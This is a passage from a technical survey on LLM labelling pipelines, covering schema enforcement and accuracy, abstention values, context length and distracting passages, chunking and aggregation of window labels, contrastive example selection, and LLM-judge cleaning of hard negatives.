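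*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Ray tested three models, each with fewer than 2 billion parameters, on 1,000 generated problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Asking for JSON in the prompt gave 61.5% valid outputs and 19.7% correct answers. Enforcing a schema that had room only for the answer raised valid outputs to 100% but lowered correct answers to 11.0%.

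The 19.7% includes correct answers inside broken JSON, which an ordinary pipeline could not have used. The figures for correct answers in a usable form are 12.0% and 11.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. So enforcement reduced the share of usable correct answers only slightly, if at all, in these pipelines.

Outputs that were valid but wrong changed much more, rising from 49.5% to 88.9%. With the prompt alone, a parser would have stopped more than a third of all outputs, and someone could have retried or reviewed them. With enforcement, it would have stopped none. At a support desk, this means that a ticket that would have waited for a person goes straight to the wrong department instead.

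One of the three models, SmolLM2, did better with enforcement because its unconstrained JSON was often broken. That fits Chavan's results. A team whose model already returns valid labels has much less to gain from enforcement.

### When enforcement lowers accuracy

Accuracy can fall even when all the JSON is valid. In a second test, Ray gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 200 requests to schedule meetings. Every output was valid with or without enforcement, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it. Of the 104 failures under enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became one for 180 minutes.

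The concentration of errors in one field suggests a fault in how this model and decoder produced that number, rather than a general loss of ability. Such a fault would be hard to predict, and a calendar would accept the booking without raising an error.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, separated the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing it. Three open models answered 200 school-level maths problems, with five repetitions:

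| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Cost of enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

Asking for JSON did little harm and helped two of the models. Enforcing JSON did almost no harm on Qwen3-8B but lost about a quarter of all answers on Llama-3.1-8B. Verma concludes that the harm comes from the decoder and depends on the model.

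*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Across six open models and three sets of reasoning problems, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. Most of the statistically significant losses were already present before the format was enforced.

Both experiments included Qwen3-8B, which helps narrow down why their results differ. Asking for JSON raised the model's score by 4.2 points in Verma's test but lowered it by an average of 9.1 points in the test by Lee and colleagues, where asking for JSON and also enforcing it lowered the score by 15.6 points. The second test used competition mathematics, which is much harder than the task in Verma's test. The prompts and schemas also differed, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

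Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the effect of a format on accuracy depends on the problem's difficulty, because a model close to its limit has to divide its effort between solving the problem and following the format. Fan asked for formats without enforcing them, and found little effect on easy problems and large losses on hard ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it was asked to fill in a long, nested schema.

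Most of that fall occurred because nearly half of Haiku's JSON answers hit the output length limit before they were finished. When Fan raised the limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, accuracy recovered to 84.0%. In Verma's test, Qwen3-8B's reasoning also ran past the limit, which lowered its score to 27.2%. The score rose when Verma reran the test with the reasoning mode switched off. Anyone measuring how much a format lowers accuracy should first count the unfinished answers.

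Length does not explain all of the losses, since GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points in Fan's test without hitting the limit. Nor does spare capacity, at least as measured by accuracy on free answers, since Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than gpt-oss-20b before enforcement and lost far more.

Newer commercial models seem to handle fixed formats better. Lee and colleagues found little or no loss in performance when they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano for structured answers. Enforcing an unusual format could still cause a large loss. GPT-5.4 nano did fine with enforced JSON, but its maths score fell by 59 points with enforced XML, an older markup format. It sometimes replaced the answer with a placeholder saying that it would proceed to solve the problem.

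These losses may apply less to labelling, because most of the large ones occurred on problems that take several steps of calculation. Deciding that a declined card belongs under billing takes few steps. Verma also tested whether models chose the right function and arguments for a request, which is closer to labelling. Enforcing the schema there made no difference to Llama-3.1-8B, which had lost 25 points on maths. The model already produced valid calls without enforcement, and 55.5% of them were correct either way.

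A current model that picks one label from a short list will therefore probably lose little accuracy when the format is enforced. But none of these experiments tested that case directly, and models differ too much for a general figure to be reliable. A team can compare results with and without enforcement on a few hundred messages that have gold labels, counting how many labels are valid, how many are correct, and how many are valid but wrong.

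### Large schemas

Some pipelines ask for dozens of fields at once. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, tested this with 35 PDF documents and five schemas of 12 to 369 fields. They ran six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, first with the schema in the prompt and then with each provider's structured output mode. Valid outputs fell from 51% with the prompt to 37% with structured output mode, even though that mode is meant to guarantee them.

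Much of the drop occurred because all three providers, which support only part of the JSON Schema standard, rejected the 31-field schema for résumés. The models had produced 26 valid résumé outputs with the schema in the prompt but produced none with structured output, which accounts for most of the net loss of 30. The 369-field schema for company financial reports failed in both modes.

Accuracy sometimes fell as well. On credit agreements, GPT-5 got 86.9% of the fields right with the schema in the prompt and 70.0% when the schema was enforced. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that keeping to a grammar over a long output may compete with attention to the document. But there were only ten credit agreements, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 improved slightly on them. On research papers, enforcement raised GPT-5.2 from 6.2% to 51.0% and GPT-5 from 0% to 32.3%. Some long outputs that had failed without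 enforcement evidently succeeded with it.

These results have little bearing on a schema with one label field. They matter more to a hospital or law firm that wants thirty labels from each document in a single request. A drop in accuracy on one type of document is harder to notice before launch than an outright rejection.

### Reason first, format later

If writing in a format interferes with working out the answer, the model can work out the answer first. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely, then convert the answer to the required format in a second request. This significantly improved accuracy over doing both at once in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened it in two. Fan got a similar result with a single prompt that told the model to think first and format afterwards. That prompt recovered about 80% of the accuracy lost to formatting for Claude Haiku 4.5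 and 87% for GPT-4o-mini.

Ray also recommends this approach, but on weaker evidence. In a small test with four models, formatting the answer after solving the problem gave 40.7% correct answers, against 26.8% for an enforced schema with only an answer field. In the calendar test, delayed formatting scored 91.5%, the same as unconstrained output, but this was almost inevitable because Ray's software only repackaged the unconstrained outputs.

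A second request roughly doubles the number of tokens, which adds up over millions of tickets. Putting a short reasoning field before the label uses fewer tokens. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o scored 17.0% on competition mathematics when the schema had only an answer field and 58.7% when it also had a reasoning field, which is about what it scored with no schema. Models that reason internally before they answer may need neither a second request nor a reasoning field.

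Cutting down the schema helps for related reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.3% with the single reasoning field, 86.0% with a medium-sized schema and 55.3% with the long one, though the length limit probably lowered the last score. Fan's larger schemas also had longer prompts and deeper nesting, so it's unclear from the experiment which of these lowered the scores. In any case, the practical step for a labelling team is to drop every field that nothing downstream uses.

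Neither change helps the model label the message "It happened again". Even if the model reasons at length and correctly concludes that the message doesn't say what happened, it must still choose billing, outage or cancellation, because the label field accepts nothing else.

### A value for "cannot tell"

The schema therefore needs an abstention value. With "cannot tell" on the list, the mask in the first example leaves all four probabilities unchanged, and the pipeline records an abstention at 80%. The value should use the same words as the prompt. If the prompt says "unclear" and the schema says "cannot tell", the mask may remove the answer that the prompt asked for. Any required quote field must also accept an empty value, or the model will have to put something in it.

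This lets a model abstain, but it doesn't make the model abstain when it should, as the altered medical exam questions showed. Verma's function-calling test also suggests this. Qwen3-8B correctly made no call on 91.5% of requests that no available function could serve, compared with 79.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 46.0% for Mistral-7B. Mistral and Llama were almost equally good at choosing the right function when there was one, so a test with only answerable requests would not have revealed the difference between them.

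None of these studies compared the same label schema with and without an abstention value such as "cannot tell". The arithmetic shows what happens when a model prefers an answer that the schema leaves out, but how often that happens depends on the messages and the model. A team can estimate the frequency by adding the value, rerunning a sample of past tickets and reading the ones whose label changes to "cannot tell".

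## How much text should the model see when it assigns a label?

A model has no basis for labeling "It happened again. Can someone look?" as billing unless its input includes an earlier message about a declined card.

More text can also mislead the model. Suppose the pipeline sends the customer's whole account history. Three years of messages might include a complaint that the app was down and a request to cancel the plan, which the customer withdrew the next day. "It happened again" could then refer to several things, each with a different label. The model could even support the label "cancellation" with a real quote, "please cancel my plan", from the withdrawn request.

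### Ways to limit the text

| Method | What the model receives | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | A set number of words on each side of a target word | A qualification further away |
| Preceding turns | The message to label and the last few before it | An older message that the customer is referring to |
| Overlapping chunks | Equal pieces of a document, each repeating the end of the one before | Links between distant passages |
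| Sections | A clause, chapter or other headed part | A definition given elsewhere |
| Retrieved passages | The passages that a search ranks highest | Passages that matter but don't resemble the search query |

A fixed window of text around the target word suits labels that depend on nearby words. In *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2025) used GPT-5 to label uses of the verb "consider" in two centuries of American English. The model saw 15 words on either side of the verb in each of 99,406 examples. It first separated evaluative uses ("they consider him intelligent") from other uses ("consider all options"), then sorted the 44,527 evaluative ones by grammatical form.

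In hand checks of more than 1,400 lines per step, 99.0% of the labels were correct in the first step and 99.2% in the second. The two researchers also read 300 lines to see whether the window contained the parts of the sentence needed for the decision, and both said it did for 294. They didn't try any other window size, so the result shows that 15 words were enough for this task, but another size might work better. The task also suited a short window, because a verb and its object are usually close together.

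Each request contained 100 of these lines, because in trials with 200 lines the accuracy dropped after about the first 100. A short window for each item therefore doesn't guarantee a short input. A support desk that puts hundreds of tickets in one request to save money could have the same problem.

For conversations, the limit is usually a number of preceding turns. *Aligning Backchannel and Dialogue Context Representations via Contrastive LLM Fine-Tuning* (Qian and Skantze, 2026) gives some idea of how quickly extra turns stop helping, although its task was not labelling. Qian and Skantze trained models to predict a listener's next short response in a phone call, such as "yeah" or "mhm". Like "It happened again", these responses make little sense alone.

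Qian and Skantze measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity fell from 10.2 with one earlier turn to 8.7 with three and 8.2 with five. Most of the drop came from the first two extra turns, but five was the maximum they tried. Customers can refer to much earlier messages, so a support desk may do better to include everything with the same ticket number than a fixed number of turns.

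Windows also need to be measured in tokens, because the model's maximum input length is set in tokens. Nautiyal, Bhatt and Nautiyal (2026), in *ChunkRank*, describe a software library that splits documents to fit a named model. When they split 500 long documents by character count instead, aiming for at most 6,000 tokens, about 0.6% of the pieces were too long, the largest by 23%. A character limit that is safe for English would let through about 20,000 tokens of Japanese. Some systems drop whatever doesn't fit without warning, which is especially dangerous if nobody reviews the label before it triggers an action.

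### Is length itself the problem?

Researchers agree that models often do worse with long inputs, but they disagree about why. A pipeline should cut all unnecessary text if length itself causes the problem, but it should mainly filter out misleading passages if they are the cause.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that longer inputs make models perform worse. They took short problems (school maths, exam questions, programming tasks and simple sums) and inserted thousands of tokens of unrelated text between the information and the question. In a separate run, they asked the models to repeat the information word for word to check that they could still find it.

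The clearest result comes from Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. With 30,000 extra tokens, the model could still recite 97% of the problems exactly, the same share as without them, but its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

Du and colleagues summarise the losses as 13.9% to 85%, by which they mean percentage points. Both figures come from runs in which the extra text was essays by the investor Paul Graham, so they include any loss caused by the essays distracting the models. The detailed results also contain smaller losses, such as 5.4 points for Llama on school maths with 7,500 extra tokens. Recitation wasn't always perfect either, as Mistral-7B's score for reciting exam questions fell by 28.9 points at 30,000 tokens.

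To remove the distraction, the researchers replaced the essays with blank space and still found losses of 7 to 48 points at 30,000 tokens. They then masked the extra tokens, so that the model could not attend to them but the question stayed just as far from the information, and found losses of 7.9 to 50 points. This is their strongest evidence that length alone is harmful.

Liu (2026) disputes that reading in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked five small open models for the code. The rest of the text was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made up of similar sentences about the codes of rivers and other things. Some of these sentences gave the same river a different code.

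Qwen2.5-1.5B still answered at least 96% of the questions correctly at 32,000 tokens with neutral text, but its accuracy was between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens with the similar sentences.

Liu's explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the tokens it has already read. If the evidence has a score of *s*\* and each other token *j* has a score of *s*ⱼ, the share of attention on the evidence is:

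*a*\* = exp(*s*\*) / (exp(*s*\*) + the sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) over all other tokens)

Suppose exp(*s*) is 100,000 for the evidence and 1 for each neutral token. With 32,000 neutral tokens, the evidence gets 100,000/132,000, or 76%, of the attention. Adding one rival that scores as high as the evidence reduces that share to 100,000/232,000, or 43%, so one misleading sentence can draw more attention away from the evidence than a book chapter of irrelevant text.

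The measurements were broadly consistent with this. In tests of up to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of the attention share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the correct answer's probability fell, while length explained 2% to 8%. Liu did not change the attention directly, so these results are correlational.

### What the masking test measures

Liu also repeated the masking test, and this is where the two studies conflict most directly:

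| | Du and colleagues | Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Solve a problem | Find a four-digit code |
| Models in the main test | Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | Five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters |
| Extra text left visible | Essays: losses of 12 to 85 points at 30,000 tokens | Neutral text: almost no loss at 32,000 tokens (Qwen2.5-1.5B) |
| Extra text masked | Losses of 8 to 50 points at 30,000 tokens | Loss of about 46 points at 32,000 tokens (Qwen2.5-1.5B) |

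In Liu's test, masking the neutral text did far more harm than showing it. That is hard to explain if masking leaves only the effect of length. Liu's explanation is that the model was never trained on text with two passages 32,000 positions apart and nothing between them, so the gap that masking creates may cause the loss.

Blank space is also a poor control. On exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no extra text, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. Thousands of consecutive spaces are presumably almost as unusual an input for a model as a gap.

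This weakens two of the three arguments for a pure length effect, but not the third, which rests on the essays. The essays are ordinary prose that doesn't obviously compete with a maths problem, yet they still greatly reduced performance. Liu did not test exam questions with more than 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text, so the experiments can't show whether such text would start to hurt at 30,000 tokens. Liu accepts that length may matter for reasoning even if it doesn't for finding a fact.

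Liu's case for competition also has a weakness. If the text gives the river two codes and doesn't indicate which is current, the question has no single right answer. Even a perfect reader would have to guess, and would give the expected code half its former probability. With one rival in a text of 2,048 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B typically gave it about a quarter. Ambiguity therefore explains a good part of the drop, but not all of it.

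At 32,000 tokens, the average text had about 50 rival codes for the same item, so even a perfect reader would have had little chance of choosing the correct one. Sentences about other items barely reduced accuracy, which stayed between 97% and 100% in texts of up to 2,048 tokens without a rival code. Every text of 4,096 tokens or more had at least one rival code, so the test doesn't show whether similar sentences about other items reduce accuracy in longer texts.

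To label a ticket, the model has to find what the customer wants and apply a definition, which is probably more like finding a code than solving competition maths problems. If so, an old message about an outage is a bigger risk than a long email signature. But the earlier message that explains "It happened again" may look much like the misleading ones. Unlike a search for similar wording, dates and ticket numbers can tell them apart.

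### Misleading passages in larger models

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tests how competing text affects answers to questions that have one right answer. It covers 18 models that were recent in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma makes retrieval software, so it has some interest in the result. In one test, the question asked for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. The misleading sentences gave advice from a college professor, or the worst advice from the classmate, so a careful reader could rule them out.

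A single misleading sentence lowered performance and four lowered it further, with larger effects in longer texts. Length and misleading content thus seem to worsen each other's effects, which is compatible with both sides of the dispute. When they failed, Claude models tended to report that they could not find an answer, which in a labelling pipeline would send too many tickets to staff. GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer, which would produce ungrounded labels.

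In Chroma's tests, all 18 models did better when the sentences in the surrounding text were shuffled than when they formed coherent essays. Chroma doesn't explain why. But if coherent prose is harder to ignore, Liu's random words and repeated sentences were easier material than Du's essays or most real documents, which may help reconcile Du's and Liu's results.

The test closest to an account history used 306 questions about long conversations between a user and an assistant. The models answered each question once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model family did better with the short version. Given the full history and asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly answered that the history gave no dates.

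The short versions came from annotations of the relevant parts, plus manual corrections. They show how much a perfect selection could gain, not how much a search program would gain if it had to find those parts itself.

None of these models is current, and the larger commercial models that Du and colleagues tested were already less affected than the small open ones. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths and 1 on exam questions. A team using a newer model should measure the effect on its own texts before building an elaborate system to avoid it.

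### When splitting helps and when it loses the answer

The obvious way to limit context is to split a document and label each piece. Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, tested this on abstracts that experts had accepted or rejected for reviews of 15 drug groups. They split each abstract into pieces of up to 800 characters, had the model label each one, and averaged the answers.

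Splitting lowered the average score on the researchers' preferred measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, from 0.363 to 0.246. This measure summarises precision and recall across all possible thresholds, so methods that rank articles finely do better on it. The comparison is unfair to splitting because each whole abstract was scored using the model's token probabilities, which can take almost any value. Each split abstract was scored by averaging yes-or-no answers for two pieces, which can only give 0, 0.5 or 1.

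Whole abstracts scored 0.228 when they also received plain yes-or-no answers, slightly below the split ones, though that figure averages two different prompts. Splitting made little difference to the final yes-or-no labels. Their Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement with the gold labels and is 0 for random guessing, was 0.179 with splitting and 0.171 without. The abstracts averaged only about 180 to 270 words, so most were probably two or three pieces long and there was little irrelevant text to remove.

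Splitting can also create bad examples. In one version of the experiment, Proboszcz and Cichosz split the worked examples in the prompt and gave each piece the label of the whole abstract. A piece that contained only background on a disease could carry the label "include", although nothing in it justified that decision. Anyone who builds training data this way introduces ungrounded labels before the model produces any output.

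Nautiyal and colleagues compared chunks with whole documents directly, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer questions. For the chunked version, their software took the first answer that any chunk produced, in document order. The scores are the share of answers that exactly matched the reference:

| Question set | Questions | Chunks | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 100 | 36.0% | 35.0% |
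| TriviaQA | 100 | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| HotpotQA | 136 | 34.6% | 55.1% |

The first two sets have questions that a single passage can answer. The documents were longer than 8,000 tokens, and the chunks held up to 6,000. The differences are only one or two questions, so this is a tie. Splitting the documents didn't save money either, because the chunks together contained slightly more tokens than the whole document.

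HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one passage. The documents averaged only about 1,300 tokens, but the researchers split them into 256-token pieces to test the effect. The test shows what is lost when the evidence is spread across pieces and the software can choose only one answer. It doesn't show that whole documents are generally better. A similar problem in labeling would be a contract that permits something in one clause and withdraws the permission in another.

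Retrieved passages can fail in a less obvious way. Circi, Lionti and colleagues (2026), in *RegExtract*, had GPT-4o extract facts from 20 documents regulating PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. They compared the full text with the ten passages that a search ranked as most relevant:

| Field | Full text | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Document's reference number | 0.53 | 0.26 |
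| Document's date | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Legal status | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Definition of PFAS | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The search query described the rules on PFAS, so the search returned passages about PFAS. Circi and colleagues suggest that it missed dates and bill numbers because they usually appear away from those passages, often without a label. The model then had to return a date from text that might not contain the right one.

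The sample is small and differs slightly between the columns, because the model gave usable output for 17 full documents and 19 shortened ones. The drop for the reference number is from nine correct documents to five. Some documents also had two valid reference numbers, and the prompt didn't specify which to use, so part of the variation may be chance. The pattern still makes sense, and it is easy to address by including the first page of every document, whatever the search returns, or by running a separate search for each field.

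Cory, Raschke and colleagues (2025), in *Word-level Annotation of GDPR Transparency Compliance in Privacy Policies*, expect the best text length to depend on the label, reasoning that models handle broad classification well with long inputs but need a narrower focus to mark exact phrases. The PFAS results only partly fit this. The definition and the date are both short, specific facts, but the narrower text helped with one and hurt the other. Narrowing the text seems to help only if the relevant passage is still included.

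### Combining the answers from fifty windows

Splitting a document also leaves the pipeline with many answers where it needs one. Suppose a law firm wants to know which contracts contain a non-compete clause. It splits each contract into 50 windows and labels the contract positive if any window is positive. In a contract without the clause, each window has a 1% chance of a false positive, independently of the others. The chance that at least one goes wrong is:

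1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.605 = 0.395

So 39.5% of the contracts without the clause get the label anyway. If 100 of 1,000 contracts have the clause and the pipeline finds them all, it also labels about 356 of the other 900. Only 22% of its positive labels are then correct, even though the model was right on 99% of the windows without the clause. To keep the false-positive rate for whole contracts at 5%, the rate per window would have to be about 0.1%. A team that measures accuracy only on windows would miss this problem.

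Real errors are correlated. If a model misreads a standard confidentiality paragraph as a non-compete clause, it will probably do so wherever that paragraph appears. Errors that cluster affect fewer contracts than independent errors would. In the extreme case, where either all of a contract's windows are mislabeled or none are, the rate stays at 1%. The true rate will usually lie between 1% and 39.5%, and measuring it requires a test on whole contracts.

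Requiring more than one positive window reduces false labels but can lose real ones. Suppose the clause appears in just one window and the model recognises it there 90% of the time. With the same 1% false-positive rate, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule for a positive label | False label when the clause is absent | Positive label when the clause is present |
|---|---|---|
| At least one window | 39.5% | 93.9% |
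| At least two windows | 8.9% | 35.9% |
| More than half of the windows | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

Most of the 35.9% is luck, because the contract gets the right label only if a second window is wrong. A majority rule makes sense for properties that run through a whole text, such as its language or main topic, but it doesn't work for a clause that appears once.

Overlap brings a similar trade-off. If each window repeats the last 200 tokens of the one before, any passage of up to 200 tokens appears whole in at least one window. For a 50,000-token contract and 1,000-token windows, the overlap raises the number of windows from 50 to 63. If errors are independent, the chance of a false label rises from 39.5% to 46.9%.

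The real increase should be smaller, because neighbouring windows share text and the model tends to make the same mistakes on both. But the overlap also undermines the two-window rule, because one misleading sentence in it can make both windows positive and count as two pieces of evidence. The rule should therefore require quotes from different places in the document.

The model also needs a way to report that a chunk contains nothing relevant. In tests by Nautiyal and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 returned no answer for 36% to 79% of chunks, depending on the question set. They believe this is why their simple rule of taking the first answer worked well. Methods that ranked the answers by how well they matched the question did worse. On the 70 Natural Questions items where the model answered from at least two chunks, the first answer was right 40.0% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the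 answer closest in meaning to the question.

Taking the first answer is risky for labels, however, because the last clause of a contract may override an earlier one, and the newest message in a thread usually matters most. Even on the factual questions in TriviaQA, always choosing the best chunk answer would have scored 68%, compared with 59% for the first answer.

### A second pass

Instead of counting votes, a pipeline can treat positive windows as candidates and ask the model to decide again with more context. The second request might contain the whole contract, or just the candidate passages and the definitions they rely on. If this pass wrongly confirms only one in ten of the falsely labelled contracts, the false-label rate falls from 39.5% to about 4%. That assumes the wording that misled the first pass won't also mislead the second, which is optimistic if the same model does both.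 The second pass can also reject correct labels, and it can't find a clause that the first pass missed unless every document goes through it.

Du and colleagues tested a related method, though not on labels. They had the model copy out the relevant information, then solve the problem in a new request that contained only the copy. When school maths problems came with 26,250 tokens of essays, the method raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. A small part of that gain was unrelated to length, because the method also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without the essays. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about collections of documents.

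The method depends on a complete and accurate copy. If the model leaves out a sentence that withdraws a permission, that sentence will be missing from the second request. Returning to the whole document avoids that risk but brings back the distracting passages. For contracts that fit within the model's maximum input length, a team could run both versions on a gold-labelled sample and see which kind of error is more common.

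A support desk can often avoid windows because ticket threads are short. It could send the current thread first and add the account history only when the model returns "cannot tell". For most tickets, the model would then never see old outages and withdrawn cancellations. However, the model tends to answer when it should abstain. If it labels "It happened again" as an outage on the first attempt, the pipeline never retrieves the account history that shows the declined card.

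## What does contrastive filtering remove, and what does it miss?

When a model labels "It happened again" as an outage, its output doesn't show that the label is a guess. A comparison can reveal the guess, for example with a similar message that has a different label, or with the same conversation with one sentence removed.

The term "contrastive filtering" has no single standard meaning, and people use it for several such comparisons. *Large Language Models can Contrastively Refine their Generation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses "contrastive" for three different steps in one pipeline that writes training sentences. One step lowers the score of words the model would also favour under the opposite instruction. Another keeps a sentence only if its paraphrase is clearly closer to it in meaning than its contradiction is. The last ignores supposed mismatches that mean nearly the same thing.

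Three operations matter most for labels: choosing near-miss pairs as prompt examples, cleaning training data in which an answer marked wrong is actually right, and comparing the labels given to a real text and an altered one.

### Near-miss pairs in the prompt

Examples that resemble the new text usually help more than random ones, but they may all have the same label. The five past tickets most similar to "My card was declined when I renewed" could all be billing tickets. They would show the model what billing tickets look like, but not how to distinguish them from similar tickets with other labels. For example, "I haven't been able to log in since I renewed" is almost as similar, but it is an outage ticket.

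EdgeLM, which Omidvartehrani, Daviran and colleagues (2026) describe in *EDGELM*, looks for examples like the login ticket. It needs a pool of items with gold labels, and by default it fills five places in the prompt:

1. It ranks the pool by similarity to the new item and takes the nearest two. If both have the same label and a different one occurs nearby, it takes the nearest example of each label instead.
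2. It fills the other three places with the most similar items that the same model got wrong when it labelled the pool without examples. The prompt shows both the wrong answer and the right one.

For the declined card, the first two places might go to another failed payment and the login ticket. One of the other places might go to "My card has expired, so please don't renew", which the model had labelled billing although the customer was cancelling.

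Omidvartehrani and colleagues tested this with five models on 15 tabular datasets. The tasks included finding wrong cells and deciding whether two records describe the same product. Compared with using the five most similar examples, EdgeLM had a higher F1 in 22 of 25 combinations of model and task, tied in one and was half a point lower in two. The average gain was about 7 points for the three small open models and about 3 for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

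The paper's results include an exception to its claim that EdgeLM matched or beat the best alternative everywhere. When Mistral-Nemo filled in missing values, random examples scored 52.4 and EdgeLM scored 50.2.

The experiment also tested each kind of example alone, but only against random examples. The random scores match those of Llama-3.1-8B in the main results, which allows a more useful comparison:

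| Task (F1, Llama-3.1-8B) | Five most similar | Contrasting labels only | Past errors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong cells | 47.4 | 47.4 | 54.3 | 58.1 |
| Matching records | 55.8 | 55.8 | 57.2 | 62.7 |
| Matching columns | 91.0 | 91.0 | 85.6 | 93.6 |
| Filling in missing values | 58.6 | 58.7 | 53.1 | 59.1 |
| Finding anomalies | 81.0 | 81.0 | 85.1 | 98.0 |

Choosing examples with contrasting labels did no better on its own than choosing them by similarity. The five nearest examples probably already included more than one label, and EdgeLM leaves such sets unchanged. The gain came from adding the model's own past errors, so a support desk's record of corrected tickets may be more useful than a search for near-miss pairs. But the tests covered only tables, and tickets are free text.

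### A rule from a mistake

A rule states the boundary between two labels, which a model would otherwise have to infer from examples. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes rules from its own mistakes, described in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* Three copies of a model label each item, and a fourth compares their reasons and picks the final label. When a copy mislabels an item during training, the system finds two similar items that it labelled correctly and asks a model what distinguishes the cases. The system merges similar rules and keeps only those that recur.

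Suppose the model labels "Your site won't take my card" as an outage, but correctly labels two similar tickets, "Your site won't load" as an outage and "My card was declined" as billing. A useful rule would be to choose billing if only the payment fails, even if the customer blames the site. A person could have written that rule, but the mistake shows that it belongs in the prompt.

Ke and colleagues collected seven datasets of texts and images, with five professional annotators labelling each item. A model's label counted as correct if at least two of the five chose it. After training on 200 items per dataset, the system was correct on 74.7% of test items, compared with 70.2% for the best alternative. Individual annotators scored 88.9%, but their test was slightly easier because a person's own label counted as one of the two needed.

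On the four text datasets, accuracy was 71.8% with the full system and 68.1% without the rules. It was 69.5% when the system wrote rules from errors alone, so contrasting the errors with similar correct cases added about two points. On the dataset closest to support tickets, which has 31 billing scenarios, the gain was only 0.7 points. A difference that small could be chance in a test of 1,000 items. Optimising the prompts cost an average of $101 per text dataset, compared with $66 for the best alternative.

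### When the "wrong" answer is right

Contrastive training data can contain wrong labels. Developers often train search models on a query, a passage that answers it, and several "hard negatives", passages that look similar but supposedly don't answer it. Usually nobody has checked these negatives. If one does answer the query, the model learns to rank a good answer lower.

In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, also known as *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used two LLM judges in sequence to look for these mistakes. GPT-4o-mini checked all the training queries that needed checking and flagged those with a suspect negative. GPT-4o, which cost about eight times as much, then checked only the flagged queries.

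Of about 680,000 queries, the first judge flagged 449,000 and the second confirmed 356,000. More than half of the queries therefore had at least one hard negative that GPT-4o classified as a correct answer. The share of flagged queries that the second judge confirmed varied by dataset. On one built from scientific papers, it confirmed only 351 of 2,068.

Thakur and colleagues then compared three ways to handle a confirmed mistake. Suppose a support desk trains a model to find tickets like "My card was declined when I renewed". One of the hard negatives is "My renewal payment bounced", which someone had filed under outage by mistake. The desk could:

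- **drop the instance**, which removes the declined-card ticket and all its comparisons;
- **drop the negative**, which removes only the bounced payment;
- **relabel the negative**, which makes the bounced payment a second correct match.

The researchers trained search models on each version of the data and scored them with nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results. On a scale of 0 to 100, the averages were:

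| Treatment | E5, all 16 test sets | E5, 7 unfamiliar test sets | Qwen2.5-7B, all 16 test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 50.8 | 42.5 | 50.4 |
| Drop the instance | 50.6 | 42.3 | – |
| Drop the negative | 51.1 | 43.1 | 50.2 |
| Relabel the negative | 51.5 | 44.5 | 51.8 |

Dropping whole instances did slightly worse than no cleaning, probably because it discarded more than half of the queries and their correct answers. Relabelling did best because it kept the query and gained another correct answer. The gains were modest, and the cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, was enough for most of the overall improvement. Relabelling on its verdict alone scored 51.4 on all the test sets and 43.7 on the unfamiliar ones.

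The judges were far from perfect. Three people checked 670 pairs of queries and negatives, and the researchers measured their agreement with each judge using Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.39 and GPT-4o-mini 0.32. One query asked which of two named magazines was about food, and the judge accepted a passage about a food magazine that was neither of the two.

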